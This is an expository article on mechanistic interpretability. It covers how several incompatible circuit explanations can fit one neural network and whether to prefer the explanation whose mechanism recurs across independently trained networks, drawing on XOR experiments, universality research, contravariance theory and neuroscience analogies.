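# Recurrence across independently trained networks as a criterion for mechanistic explanations

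## Why one network admits several mechanistic explanations

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes which algorithm the network runs and which of its parts carry out each step. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability test these explanations by experimenting on the network. Quite often, several explanations pass the tests even though they cannot all be true. One proposed solution, the recurrence criterion, is to prefer the explanation that also holds in other networks trained separately on the same kind of task. People disagree about whether this criterion is sound.

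### Networks, features and circuits

An artificial neural network turns an input (an image, a sentence) into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure but do not write the algorithm it produces, which is hard to work out from the trained weights.

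Training also depends on chance. A random number generator sets the starting weights and shuffles the examples, and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. The rest of the setup is the training recipe, which consists of the architecture (how the units connect), the size, the data, and the settings of the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce networks with different weights, but often very similar behaviour.

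A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either in a single neuron or as a direction in its activations, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. For example, an image classifier may represent curves with a neuron that responds to them. Researchers have not settled on a definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) reserve the word for units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the activity predict the presence of a concept and that changing the activity alter what the network does. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a given task.

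To find out whether a part matters, researchers intervene on it. The bluntest method is ablation, which replaces the part's activation with zero or an average to see how much the output suffers. The result depends heavily on the replacement. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Giving the twelve neurons the values they take on other capital-city questions left the margin unchanged, because those values hardly vary between questions. The model therefore depends on the neurons' signal, but there is no evidence here that the signal carries information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

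An interchange intervention tests an explanation more precisely. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation of some part. They then run it on another input, the base, and overwrite the same part's activation with the recorded one. If the part holds the variable that the explanation assigns to it, the output should match what the explanation's algorithm would give for the base input with that variable set to its value from the source.

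### Two decompositions of XOR

The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two binary inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates. One is to join "A OR B" and "NOT (A AND B)" with AND. Another is to join "A AND NOT B" and "B AND NOT A" with OR.

| A | B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | joined with AND | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | joined with OR |
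|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two output columns are identical, so inputs and outputs alone can't show which combination of gates a network uses, but an interchange intervention might. Suppose both inputs are 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. If a neuron computes "A OR B", copying its value from the source run into the base run changes it from 0 to 1. "NOT (A AND B)" keeps its base value of 1, so the output flips to 1. If the neuron instead computes "A AND NOT B", its value is 0 in both runs and the output stays at 0. Because the two explanations predict different results, one might expect such experiments to rule out all but one explanation.

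### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters the data determine uniquely. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations of one network all pass. Two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

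Méloux and colleagues tested the field's two broad strategies for finding explanations. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's answers on its own, and then work out what its neurons compute. They test the circuit by its error, which is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network. They test their interpretation of the neurons by its consistency, which requires that running the network and then reading off a gate's value gives the same result as reading off the earlier gates and then applying the logic. In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for neurons whose states correspond to its variables. They test this mapping by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the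 algorithm give the same output. A mapping is perfect if its accuracy is 100 per cent.

Their example network computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It is small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 with zero error. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from candidate algorithms and looking for mappings onto the network. They tried only two candidates and found 159 perfect mappings, not counting those contained in a larger one. Both candidates had perfect mappings, so the test could not determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is implemented.

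One neuron can have several readings because interpreting it as a binary gate requires choosing a threshold for its activation. Méloux and colleagues give the details for another XOR network with the same layout. In one of its circuits, a neuron in the first hidden layer has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, its lowest when both are 1, and an intermediate activation when they differ. A threshold of −0.003 separates the case of two 1s from the rest, so the neuron computes "NOT (A AND B)". A threshold of 0.321 separates the case of two 0s, so it computes "NOT (A OR B)". Its neighbour in the same layer shows the same pattern, so either neuron can be assigned the first gate and the other the second, with the later gates adjusted to match. The circuit has 24 consistent readings, twelve for each assignment.

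Some of this surplus is less troubling than the rest. For the same network, the team enumerated 56 formulas for XOR and found that four had perfect mappings, twelve mappings in total. Two of the four, "NOT (A AND B), AND (A OR B)" and "NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))", are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, the standard rules for moving a negation through AND and OR. The other two only repeat a step already in the shorter formulas. Someone who regards these as one algorithm in four notations will see little disagreement about what this network computes. The interchange test also removes some of the ambiguity that consistency leaves, since in all twelve mappings the second neuron of the first layer computes AND or its negation, never OR. The mappings still differ in where they place the OR gate, which can be either the first or the third neuron.

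The number of valid explanations grows quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues repeated the exercise on many networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because they left the densest circuits out of the search to keep it feasible. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping.

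Training a network on more tasks has the opposite effect. With the width fixed at three, the team trained networks to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and showed no clear change after that. This makes sense because XOR has only four distinct inputs, so an explanation has very little behaviour to match, and a network that computes several gates has fewer spare neurons. A large language model is far wider than any of these networks and performs far more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects on its number of explanations, and the toy experiments do not show which is stronger.

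The cause seems to be permissive tests rather than poor training. Training the networks to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly, and the team even found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

### Larger networks

Researchers can't count every circuit in a network of realistic size, but they can still find counterexamples to uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through each of these, so if the full network has any valid circuits, it has at least 3,209.

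Later evidence comes from language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) suggest that non-identifiability persists up to 1.4 billion parameters (roughly, weights), based on their results on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Yavuz used two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Overwriting twelve neurons with their values from the first-step question usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. Among the riddles where overwriting the whole group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the preference in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were more common where the model was less sure of its answer, though this pattern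 came from an exploratory analysis. The result is narrower than the one for XOR because these are sets of neurons, not complete circuits.

The explanation also depends on the analyst's choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the settings of the circuit search for one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. All the settings came from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that could be turned into a claim, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections. The circuit placed the computation mainly in the early layers in 47.9 per cent of cases and in the late layers in 43.6 per cent. Two analysts with different settings would disagree about the layers 57 per cent of the time. Part of this disagreement comes from comparing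 circuits of very different sizes, and it falls to 27 per cent when size is held fixed.

It is unclear how many of these explanations are really different. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structurally distinct circuits implement identical functions, which would make many of the rival explanations harmless variants. Mahale applied their measures of agreement to his own circuits and got a different result. Two circuits tended to get a similar share of examples right, but they agreed on which examples barely more than chance would predict. Counting the explanations in a large model therefore requires first deciding when two of them are the same, and formal tests for that are a separate topic.

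### Remedies, and the recurrence criterion

One response is to accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network, whether or not it is the only one. They also discuss several stricter standards for those who want a single explanation. Preferring the sparsest circuit, the obvious option, did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

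They are more hopeful about a stricter use of causal abstraction, the theory behind the interchange test. The full theory requires an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, and a researcher who leaves out a component must justify the omission causally. They also discuss a framework from Vilas and colleagues, modelled on cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers come to trust an explanation because it passes many different tests at several levels. Finally, they accept that a unique explanation may be out of reach, as it is in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same observations.

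Recurrence in other networks is not among the remedies they develop. The nearest they come is a remark that an explanation becomes more trustworthy if it shows properties such as invariances, and they do not extend this to invariance across separately trained networks. The recurrence criterion makes that extension:

*Of the explanations that fit a target network equally well, prefer the one whose mechanism recurs in reference networks.*

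The target network is the one whose mechanism a researcher wants to explain. The researcher compares it with separately trained reference networks, and a mechanism recurs if it is present in several of them. Let *E* be the set of explanations that pass every accepted test on the target, and let *r*(*e*) be the share of reference networks that contain the mechanism described by explanation *e*. The criterion selects the explanation in *E* with the highest *r*(*e*). It is a tie-breaker, so an explanation that fails a test on the target is excluded even if its mechanism recurs in the reference networks.

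An explanation's algorithm can recur across networks, as can the roles that parts play in it, but particular neurons cannot. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer along with their connections leaves the network's computation unchanged, so "the third neuron" in one network has no natural counterpart in another. In the XOR example, we could use the criterion to favour one set of gates over another, but not to decide whether the first or the third neuron is the OR gate.

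The criterion also leaves open how the reference networks should differ from the target, and recurrence means something different in each case:

- If only the seed differs, recurrence shows that the recipe leads to the mechanism whatever the accidents of training. A quirk of the recipe would recur just as reliably.
- If size differs too, the mechanism does not depend on how much room the network has. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares both seeds and sizes, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters.
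- A different architecture rules out that the mechanism is a product of one wiring plan. This is a much stronger demand, and the universality hypothesis as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) formulates it includes it: shared principles should appear regardless of architecture or starting weights.
- With different data, a failure to recur is hard to interpret, because the reference networks may have had a different problem to solve.

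Even a change of seed alone can change how many components a model needs for a task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five GPT-2-type models that differ only in seed. They used interchange interventions to look for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that carries the answer in a task of picking the right name. At their main threshold, all five models needed two heads. When they required a success rate above 95 per cent, some models needed two and others three, although all five were about equally accurate.

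### Shared mechanisms and the choice of an explanation

Researchers call the similarity between separately trained networks universality. Bereska and Gavves describe a strong and a weak hypothesis about it. The strong hypothesis is that networks trained in similar ways learn the same specific features and circuits. The weak one is that networks share underlying principles but implement them in partly arbitrary features and circuits. Bereska and Gavves judge that the evidence favours the weak hypothesis, partly because of *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), in which Chughtai and colleagues studied small networks that learn group operations such as modular addition. Barez and colleagues reach a similar verdict but define the two versions differently. For them, weak universality means that networks converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, however they encode them, and strong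 universality means that the internal representations converge as well.

Both versions are claims about networks in general, and a survey of many networks can support or undermine them. The recurrence criterion is a rule about what to believe about one network. Each could hold without the other, so evidence of shared mechanisms does not necessarily support the rule. Suppose that all XOR networks trained with a certain recipe have the same features and circuits, and that the tests allow the same few dozen explanations for every one of them. Strong universality would be true, but every explanation would recur equally often, so the criterion could not be used to choose between them. If networks mostly differ, a researcher might still prefer an explanation whose mechanism appears in a third of the reference networks to a rival whose mechanism appears in none.

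The target network may also be an exception. If ninety-nine networks out of a hundred build XOR from "A OR B" and "NOT (A AND B)", the hundredth may still build it from "A AND NOT B" and "B AND NOT A". This exception would barely weaken universality as a claim about what networks generally do, but an explanation of the hundredth network based on the other ninety-nine would be wrong.

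## The case for preferring the explanation that recurs

Few authors defend the recurrence criterion as a rule for explaining a single network. Most researchers who look for recurring mechanisms want to know what networks have in common, so the case for the criterion draws on arguments they made for other purposes. Schiffman (2026) comes closest to stating the criterion explicitly in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, calling invariance "a reliable criterion for distinguishing structural essence from artifact" where features and circuits differ from one transformer to the next.

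### Accidents of a single run

Schiffman argues that anyone who studies a single network risks describing accidents of one training run. Schiffman proposes looking for what stays the same across separately trained networks, much as mathematicians study a matrix through its eigenvalues, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates. In one experiment, small transformers trained from different seeds had very different weights but shared a compact structure that matched the process that generated their training data.

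If a mechanism arose by chance in one training run out of twenty, independently each time, the probability of finding it in at least nine of ten further runs would be about 2 in 100 billion. Finding it that often would therefore justify concluding that the runs have a common cause, such as the task, the data, the architecture or the optimiser.

Neuroscientists who train networks as models of the brain reason in the same way. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that several internal structures can solve the same task, and recommends checking results across several independent runs to separate robust mechanisms from artifacts of one run. Olah and colleagues, whose 2020 "Circuits" programme made the universality claim prominent, had the larger ambition of a "periodic table" of visual features. If the claim held in its strongest form, researchers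 could draw up such a table and expect to find the same features in model after model.

This argument does not directly give a rule for explaining one network, because "accident" can mean two things. An explanation may be false of the target network and pass the tests by luck, or it may be true and describe a mechanism that arose there by chance. Recurrence helps to expose a lucky fit if the luck depends on details of one network's weights, like the activation thresholds that gave one XOR neuron two readings. But a mechanism that arose in the target by chance is still real, even if it is rare. Schiffman can set both kinds of accident aside because the aim there is to learn what transformers must do, not what they happen to do. Someone explaining a particular network needs a further reason to think that the network is typical.

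The common cause may also lie more in the training method than in the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to train networks one after another, penalising each new network if a linear map can too easily predict its activity from that of its predecessors. On classic neuroscience tasks, ordinary training tends to produce networks that store information in stable or slowly changing states. The penalised networks stored it in constantly changing patterns of activity, and some did better under difficult conditions absent from training. The tasks therefore allowed more than one kind of solution, and ordinary training favoured one.

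This result does little to weaken the recurrence criterion. If the target network was also trained in the ordinary way, the bias that shaped the reference networks also shaped it. The result is a problem only for the inference that, because a solution recurs, the task can't be solved any other way.

### Hard tasks and the number of solutions

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) gives a reason to expect trained networks to be typical. Its contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has among networks of a given size, and the more any two solutions will resemble each other. Cao and Yamins used the principle to explain why networks trained on tasks such as vision come to resemble areas of the brain, although nobody designed them to. If the principle is right, reference networks would be a good guide to the target when the task is hard,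 and XOR, with its four inputs, would be a poor guide to how varied a language model's solutions are.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle on 3,400 recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. The team trained the networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing the strength of two pulses separated by a delay, generating a sine wave of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights and stopped training each one shortly after its error fell to a fixed level, so that all 50 performed about equally well.

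They then compared the networks' dynamics, weights and behaviour. For dynamics, they approximated each network's activity by a linear rule that predicts the next state from the current one, and measured the distance between two networks' rules after the rotation that best aligned them. They compared weights after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when the trial, or the delay between the pulses, lasted twice as long as in training.

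| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Wider network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks require more of it, and Huang and colleagues think this makes the networks' weights diverge because each network has to move further from its own random starting point. The effect of difficulty held whether they added channels, lengthened the delay between the pulses, or required the size of the difference as well as its sign. The effect of width is encouraging for large models, but the team found it while holding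 the strength of feature learning constant. Under standard settings, wider networks often learn fewer new features, which can make their dynamics less alike.

These results support the contravariance principle for dynamics, with important limits. The networks became more alike, but samples of activity from two networks still differed, on average, about ten times as much as two samples from the same network. The pattern also depends on what is being compared. When Huang and colleagues compared snapshots of activity and ignored how one state leads to the next, similarity no longer changed consistently with task difficulty.

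A more serious limit is that they left for future work the tasks that have several qualitatively different solutions. Those are the tasks on which a researcher most needs a way to choose between explanations. A fall in the average distance between networks does not show that the networks all use one algorithm, because they might still form two groups, each tighter than before. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes such tasks. Networks trained with identical settings gave identical outputs during training but found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes.

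### A mathematical version of the principle

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the contravariance principle. They define two degrees of similarity between layers of two networks. The layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

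They measure a task's difficulty by counting the neurons whose non-linearity the task forces a network to use. Let *m* be the smallest number of such neurons that a layer can have in a network that solves the task, and let *d* be the layer's total number of neurons. Their first theorem is that if two networks solve the task and are weakly aligned at both this layer and the next, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's neurons must match one to one. For example, if the task forces a layer of 100 neurons to use the non-linearity of 80 of them, at least 80 per cent of the layer's neurons must match.

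The proof is easiest to follow for the ReLU, a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each ReLU neuron that matters to the task produces a kink in the next layer's activations at the point where the neuron's input crosses zero. A linear map of the kind used in the definition can stretch or rotate a kink but cannot remove it. So if two networks are linear transformations of each other both before and after the non-linearity, their kinks must be in the same places, and they must therefore have matching neurons.

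The second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared. It also requires each earlier layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no neuron duplicates what others compute. Strong alignment then spreads backwards through the network, one layer at a time. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible weight settings.

If trained networks met these conditions, they would almost inevitably share mechanisms on hard tasks. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks meet them. Real networks may not be minimal, and training may move weights towards the exceptional settings, although Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason why it should. They suspect that large models use many of the neurons in each layer, since making models larger continues to improve their predictions, but nobody has measured this directly. The XOR networks in which Méloux and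 colleagues counted explanations had more neurons than the task needs, so the second theorem does not apply to them.

Even a perfect match between two networks would not show how to explain either one, because both would have the same ambiguities. Harder tasks may reduce this ambiguity as well, as happened, up to a point, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once. If so, researchers would have fewer explanations to choose from on the same tasks where the reference networks are most informative.

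### Convergence across different tasks

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they are trained on different tasks and different kinds of data. The main evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. For each image and its caption, researchers list the other images that the vision model represents most similarly to that image, and the other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that caption. The two lists have more image-caption pairs in common when the models are more capable.

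Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, re-examined this evidence together with three revisions of the hypothesis that appeared in 2026:

- Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores for the level that randomly paired inputs would reach. The overlap between near neighbours still grew with model size, but a measure based on all distances at once largely lost its trend. They therefore limited the hypothesis to local neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues show that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, so convergence on the larger scale remains an open question.
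- Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses on larger sets of images and captions if the length of the lists stays fixed, and inferred that models share only coarse structure. Part of the collapse has a simpler cause. In a larger set the nearest neighbours lie closer together, so lists of the same length test finer distinctions.
- You and colleagues reported convergence in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But about 88 per cent of the links that the models share join an input to its single nearest neighbour, so this mostly repeats the evidence from neighbour lists.

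The hypothesis supports the recurrence criterion only indirectly. All of these measures describe which inputs a model treats as similar, and two networks could treat the same inputs as similar while computing their answers with different algorithms. Barez and colleagues also find the evidence from representational similarity fragile, and give more weight to specific attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. Yamins and Nayebi would expect much less similarity between networks trained on different tasks than between networks trained on the same one.

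### Unification: evidence or convenience?

One explanation that covers many networks does more than a collection of explanations that each cover one. Philosophers of science call this unification, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, include it among the virtues that should guide the choice between mechanistic explanations. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. They start from a dispute in which two teams proposed incompatible explanations of networks trained on group operations, and judge that current interpretability methods often neglect unification.

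Their definition makes it possible to check whether unification deserves this status. Let *x*₁ to *xₙ* be the observations and *E* the explanation. The co-explanation of *E* is

log [ P(*x*₁, …, *xₙ* | *E*) / ( P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*xₙ* | *E*) ) ]

The fraction compares the joint probability of the observations with the product of their separate probabilities. Unification is the average of the same quantity over the data one might have observed.

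Suppose ten networks all use algorithm A. One hypothesis is that the training recipe determines a single algorithm for all of them, with A and B equally likely beforehand. The probability that all ten use A is then 1/2, which is 512 times the product of their separate probabilities, 1/1,024. A rival hypothesis is that each network independently has an equal chance of learning A or B. The probability that all ten use A is then only 1/1,024, equal to the product of their separate probabilities. The observations therefore favour the unifying hypothesis by 512 to 1.

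A third hypothesis is that every network trained with the recipe uses A. It gives the ten results a probability of 1, higher than either of the others does, but its co-explanation is zero because each result is already certain on its own under this hypothesis. The evidence for a hypothesis depends on the probability it gives to all the observations together. Unification is a sign of truth when it raises that probability, and is otherwise only convenient.

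Some arguments for shared mechanisms are based only on convenience. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write that without universality, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure", because each network could have its own procedure for the same task. This gives researchers a good reason to hope for shared mechanisms, but it does not make a particular network more likely to have one.

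Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that appeal to general laws, which they contrast with coincidences. All gases expand when heated at constant pressure, so we can expect the next gas we test to expand too. But if all the members of a school board happen to be bald, we can't infer that the next member will be. The recurrence criterion depends on "networks trained with this recipe use A" being more like the statement about gases. It will be if something in the recipe causes networks to use A, or if the task is too hard for them to solve any other way.

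### The criterion as a calculation

Bayesian probability shows how much weight recurrence should carry. Suppose algorithms A and B both fit the target, and let *p* be the share of networks trained with the same recipe that use A. A researcher starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The researcher then examines ten reference networks and finds A in nine and B in one.

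A given value of *p* makes this result likely in proportion to *p*⁹(1 − *p*). The probability that the target uses A is the average of *p*, weighted by that expression:

∫ *p*¹⁰(1 − *p*) d*p* / ∫ *p*⁹(1 − *p*) d*p* = (1/132) / (1/110) = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. When *k* of *n* networks have A, the general formula is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. The answer is a little below 9/10 because ten networks are a small sample.

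Evidence from the target itself changes the odds. A probability of 10/12 corresponds to odds of 5 to 1 in favour of A. Suppose an experiment on the target gives a result that is twenty times as likely if the target uses B as if it uses A. Dividing 5 by 20 gives odds of 1 to 4, so the probability of A falls to 0.20. The table shows how the probability of A depends on the number of reference networks.

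| Reference networks that use A | Probability that the target uses A | After a test that favours B by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none examined | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

On this account, the recurrence criterion supplies a prior, a starting probability that direct evidence can overturn. If A and B pass every test on the target equally well, the odds don't change and the more common algorithm remains more likely, as in the original tie-breaker. The calculation also covers cases in which the tests on the target favour one algorithm without being conclusive. If 99 of 100 reference networks use A, a result that favours B by 20 to 1 still leaves A more likely, but one that favours B by 1,000 to 1 would reduce the probability of A to about 0.05.

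The probability also depends on the uniform prior. If there are five candidate algorithms instead of two, and every way of dividing the networks among them is equally likely beforehand, nine results out of ten give A a probability of 10/15, or about 0.67. A researcher who is certain that each run is an independent toss of a fair coin between two algorithms would stay at 0.50 whatever the other networks contained. Disagreement about the criterion is therefore partly disagreement about *p*. Someone who accepts the contravariance principle will expect *p* to be close to 0 or 1 on hard tasks, so that even a few reference networks are informative. Values in between will seem more likely to someone impressed by the recurrent networks that split into a handful of classes.

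The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the target is exchangeable with the reference networks, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the probabilities. This is reasonable if the networks differ only in seed and the researcher picked the target at random, but not if they picked it because it behaves strangely. The second is that the researcher identified the reference networks' mechanisms correctly. This is harder to guarantee, because tests that cannot distinguish A from B in the target may also fail in the other networks. If the ten identifications were no better than guesses, the probability that the target uses A would return to 0.50.

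## The case for explaining each network from its own evidence

The calculation above assumes that the target is exchangeable with the reference networks and that researchers have identified those networks' mechanisms correctly. Critics of the recurrence criterion can reject either assumption. On their view, someone who wants to know how a network works should run better experiments on that network.

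*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by Trott, uses two terms from psychology to describe the disagreement. Nomothetic research looks for general laws, while idiographic research describes a single case. Trott thinks interpretability is mostly nomothetic, because its researchers hope to find circuits that many models share, but accepts that generalisation doesn't matter to anyone whose aim is idiographic. This concession is relevant to the recurrence criterion, which is a rule about a single network.

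### Frequencies and individuals

The target network may be an exception, like the hundredth XOR network in the earlier example. This matters more if networks that behave alike often differ inside. Neuroscientists have studied a clear case of such differences in lobsters.

The pyloric rhythm is a three-phase pattern of nerve activity that moves a lobster's foregut. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of the circuit behind it, with three model neurons and seven synapses (the connections between neurons). They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which made 20,250,000 circuits. They measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst, and counted a simulated circuit as working if all 15 fell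 within the normal range. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2 per cent) worked. These included every combination of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from no connection to a very strong one.

Prinz and colleagues suggest that animals may regulate the circuit's output rather than the strength of each synapse. Training a neural network is similar, since the error it reduces usually depends only on the outputs. A more recent simulation, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, used circuits whose bursts all started and ended in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that artificial networks differing only in seed can make nearly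 the same predictions on familiar data but vary in how strongly each input affects the output.

Combining individuals can also produce a description that fits none of them. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances, which determine how easily different ions cross the cell membrane. In 164 of them, each burst of activity had exactly one spike. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst, because one-spike neurons need a low value of either the sodium conductance or one of the potassium conductances. When those two conductances are plotted against each other, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average lies outside it.

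The recurrence criterion avoids this failure because it counts mechanisms instead of averaging them, so it always selects a mechanism that some network has. The problem returns if researchers count the parts of a circuit separately. Suppose a circuit can have three parts and each of three networks has a different two of them. Every part occurs in two of the three networks, which suggests a circuit with all three parts, although no network has it. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several components together in the same animal, and researchers who compare networks should likewise count whole mechanisms.

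The lobster study also includes a frequency that does help predict individual cases. Three of the six strengths tested for the seventh synapse, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, were above 3 nanosiemens, so half of all the simulated circuits exceeded that level. Only 0.1 per cent of the working circuits did. One could therefore confidently predict that this synapse would be weak in a new lobster, and it is weak in real lobsters.

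The other six synapses are less of a problem for the criterion than they seem. The simulations show which circuits could produce the rhythm, not how often each occurs in real lobsters. *Models Wagging the Dog* examines whether a database of simulated circuits is suitable for deciding how much real ones vary. Trained networks may likewise use only a few of the possible solutions, as happened with the recurrent networks that ordinary training pushed towards stable states. Circuits with different synaptic strengths can also use the same algorithm. An algorithm's frequency in the population is a good guide to the target only if the algorithm is like the seventh synapse rather than the other six. Researchers have to examine several networks to find out whether it is.

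### When the same tie recurs

The criterion can't distinguish between explanations A and B if both fit every reference network, as in the earlier example of identical XOR networks. Even a thousand such networks wouldn't change the relative odds of A and B. In the dispute over networks trained on group operations, for instance, other researchers contested an explanation even though it had recurred.

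In the toy networks of Méloux and colleagues, such ambiguity persisted when the training data changed. Networks with three neurons per hidden layer, each trained to compute one logic gate, had an average of 2.70 algorithms with a perfect mapping, excluding trivial variants such as negated gates. With noise added to the training inputs, the average was 2.56, a difference that chance could easily explain. In 100 further runs, changing how often each input appeared in training also had no significant effect on the number of algorithms. If the same algorithms have a perfect mapping in every network, retraining can't help researchers choose between them, but the averages don't show whether this is the case.

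*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a tie between explanations that examining more networks could not break. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, left and right, each copy X, and the output is "left OR right". A circuit that contains only the left node reproduces every answer, because the output still equals X when the right node is ablated to zero. So do the circuit with only the right node and the circuit with both. A preference for simplicity rules out the circuit with both nodes but leaves the other two tied. No rule that treats the nodes alike can choose between them, and this includes the recurrence criterion, because every network with this structure contains both circuits.

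Intervening on a single network is enough to settle the question. Setting the left node to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but a circuit without the left node predicts 0, so the right-only circuit is wrong. Doing the same with the right node rules out the left-only circuit. That leaves only the explanation with both nodes, which the preference for simplicity had removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if some explanation answers every question exactly, asking further questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. It also acknowledges that in large networks researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways.

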